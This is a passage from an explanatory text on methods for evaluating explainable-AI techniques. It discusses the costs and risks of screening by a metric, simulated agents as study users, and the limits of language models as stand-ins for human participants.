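Screening saves £1,350 in payments, which is very little compared with a researcher's salary, so cost is a weak reason to leave people out of studies of this kind. Cost matters more when the participants have to be specialists. At £100 an hour, the same 200 hours would cost £20,000 and the 50 hours £5,000, and the team might not be able to find 600 specialists.

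Fifty people per method may also be too few. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points if accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.173. In the group with perfect heatmaps, the standard deviation was 0.237. If every group varied that much, the team would need about 94 people per method, and the payments would rise to £3,384 for twelve methods and £846 for three.

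Testing fewer methods also produces fewer false alarms, because there are fewer pairs to compare. Three methods make only three pairs, while twelve make 66. If all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about three "significant" differences on average.

Screening with a metric can eliminate the method people would have understood best. Suppose a team screens by deletion score and keeps the top three methods, which all produce scattered dots from which people correctly predict 60% of the model's outputs. The fourth-ranked method marks one clear region, and people would have predicted 70% of the outputs with it, but it missed the top three because the region includes some irrelevant pixels. The team picks one of the 60% methods without learning that the fourth was better. Similarly, if Kares and colleagues had tested only the method with the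 best deletion score in their experiment, they would have kept guided backpropagation and dropped Grad-CAM, whose users made the best estimates of the network's accuracy.

When a metric narrows twelve methods to three, the chance that it drops the best one depends on how closely its scores track people's performance. If there is no relationship, it drops the best method 75% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 across methods, it still does so about 40% of the time, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. That is much better than picking three methods at random, but it doesn't justify claiming to have found the best of the twelve.

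The team can reduce the risk by removing only clearly unfaithful methods and treating nearly equal scores as ties. If it expects to do many similar comparisons, it could also test all twelve methods once and check whether the metric would have picked the right ones. That would cost £1,350 more than screening the first time, but would provide some of the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for. One such test wouldn't be conclusive, because with only twelve methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

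### Simulated users

Another way to save money is to replace the participants with a program. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a separate machine learning model, which they call an agent, to do the task that people would do in a study. To simulate a forward-simulation study, for example, they proceed like this:

1. Collect many inputs, along with the explanation and the model's output for each.
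2. Train the agent to predict the output from the input and the explanation.
3. Test the agent on new cases.
4. Repeat with each explanation method, and once with no explanation.

If the agent predicts much better with one method's explanations, those explanations must contain information useful for the task. Chen and colleagues intend this test to guide human studies, not replace them. They compared the agents with people on three tasks. The human results for forward simulation came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per condition.

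In the counterfactual task, participants said whether the model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the data-error task, they said whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature. The agents' figures come from the largest setting in each experiment.

| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
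|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

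The large gaps also appeared with people. LIME was far ahead on the counterfactual question, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on the data error. The best method depended on the task, which a faithfulness score computed without reference to a task couldn't have shown.

On the counterfactual question, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages were in the opposite order, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not apply to people.

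SHAP may even have misled people on that question. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 35% to 48%, which is worse than guessing if both answers were equally common. A positive SHAP value doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, but people may have assumed it did. The agent trained on the correct answers and didn't start with that assumption.

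An agent can also use information that people would never notice. If an explanation method hid the model's output in the sixth decimal place of its first attribution, the agent would soon learn to read it and score 100%, even though the explanation would teach people nothing. The agent could also learn to exploit the highlighted punctuation, so its success doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues therefore advise choosing candidates that also do well on measures such as faithfulness and stability.

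#### Language models as participants

A language model can act as a study participant without special training. A researcher gives it the study's instructions, describes the person it should imitate and records its answers. Some studies have found that these answers match people's, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that they are unreliable in new situations far from the training data. This is a serious problem for studies of new explanation methods, which are meant to find out how people react to something they haven't seen before.

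In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of programs that learn a person's preferred writing style. GPT-4o didn't imitate people's behaviour accurately, but Gröner and Chiou don't treat this as evidence for or against simulated participants in general. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, and judging a heatmap is a different task from choosing a writing style.

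The answers also depend on choices unrelated to the explanation. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists the underlying model, the description of the person, the prompt wording, the order of the options and the answer format. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) recounts an experiment in which different models gave very different answers from the same description. Only one model produced the expected result, that the wording of a choice sways economists less than laypeople. A team could therefore change which explanation scores best by changing the simulated participant, much as it could by changing the baseline in a deletion test.

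Simulated participants can also be too accurate, as *UnexpectedParrots* mentions from earlier work. In forward simulation, a language model that easily works out the rule from an explanation could make the explanation look clear even if most people wouldn't understand it.

*UnexpectedParrots* suggests a more modest use. It has language models answer a study's questions before people do, then examines the models' written reasoning for signs that different groups might interpret a question differently. The researcher can then reword the question. Mistakes in the simulation do little harm because people still provide the results.

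Researchers who substitute language models for people need evidence that the two behave alike on the task in question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists attempts to provide such evidence in other fields. In one, people led teams of AI agents and teams of humans, and their performance in the two settings correlated at 0.81. That is encouraging for tests of leadership, but it doesn't show that a language model reads a heatmap as a loan officer would.

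The choice of people for the comparison also matters. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a study with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. A simulation that matched them might not match loan applicants.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues would make a good test, because they have published their data and the code that generates the curves. Researchers could create new curves, which no language model has seen in training, and show them to simulated participants with heatmaps at all four levels of correctness. Their average accuracy would have to fall as people's did when the heatmaps got worse, and they would have to differ from one another as people did, with some learning the rule and others not. If they all scored close to the human average with perfect heatmaps, the average would be right, but a bank relying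 on the simulation wouldn't learn that its explanation fails completely for many customers.
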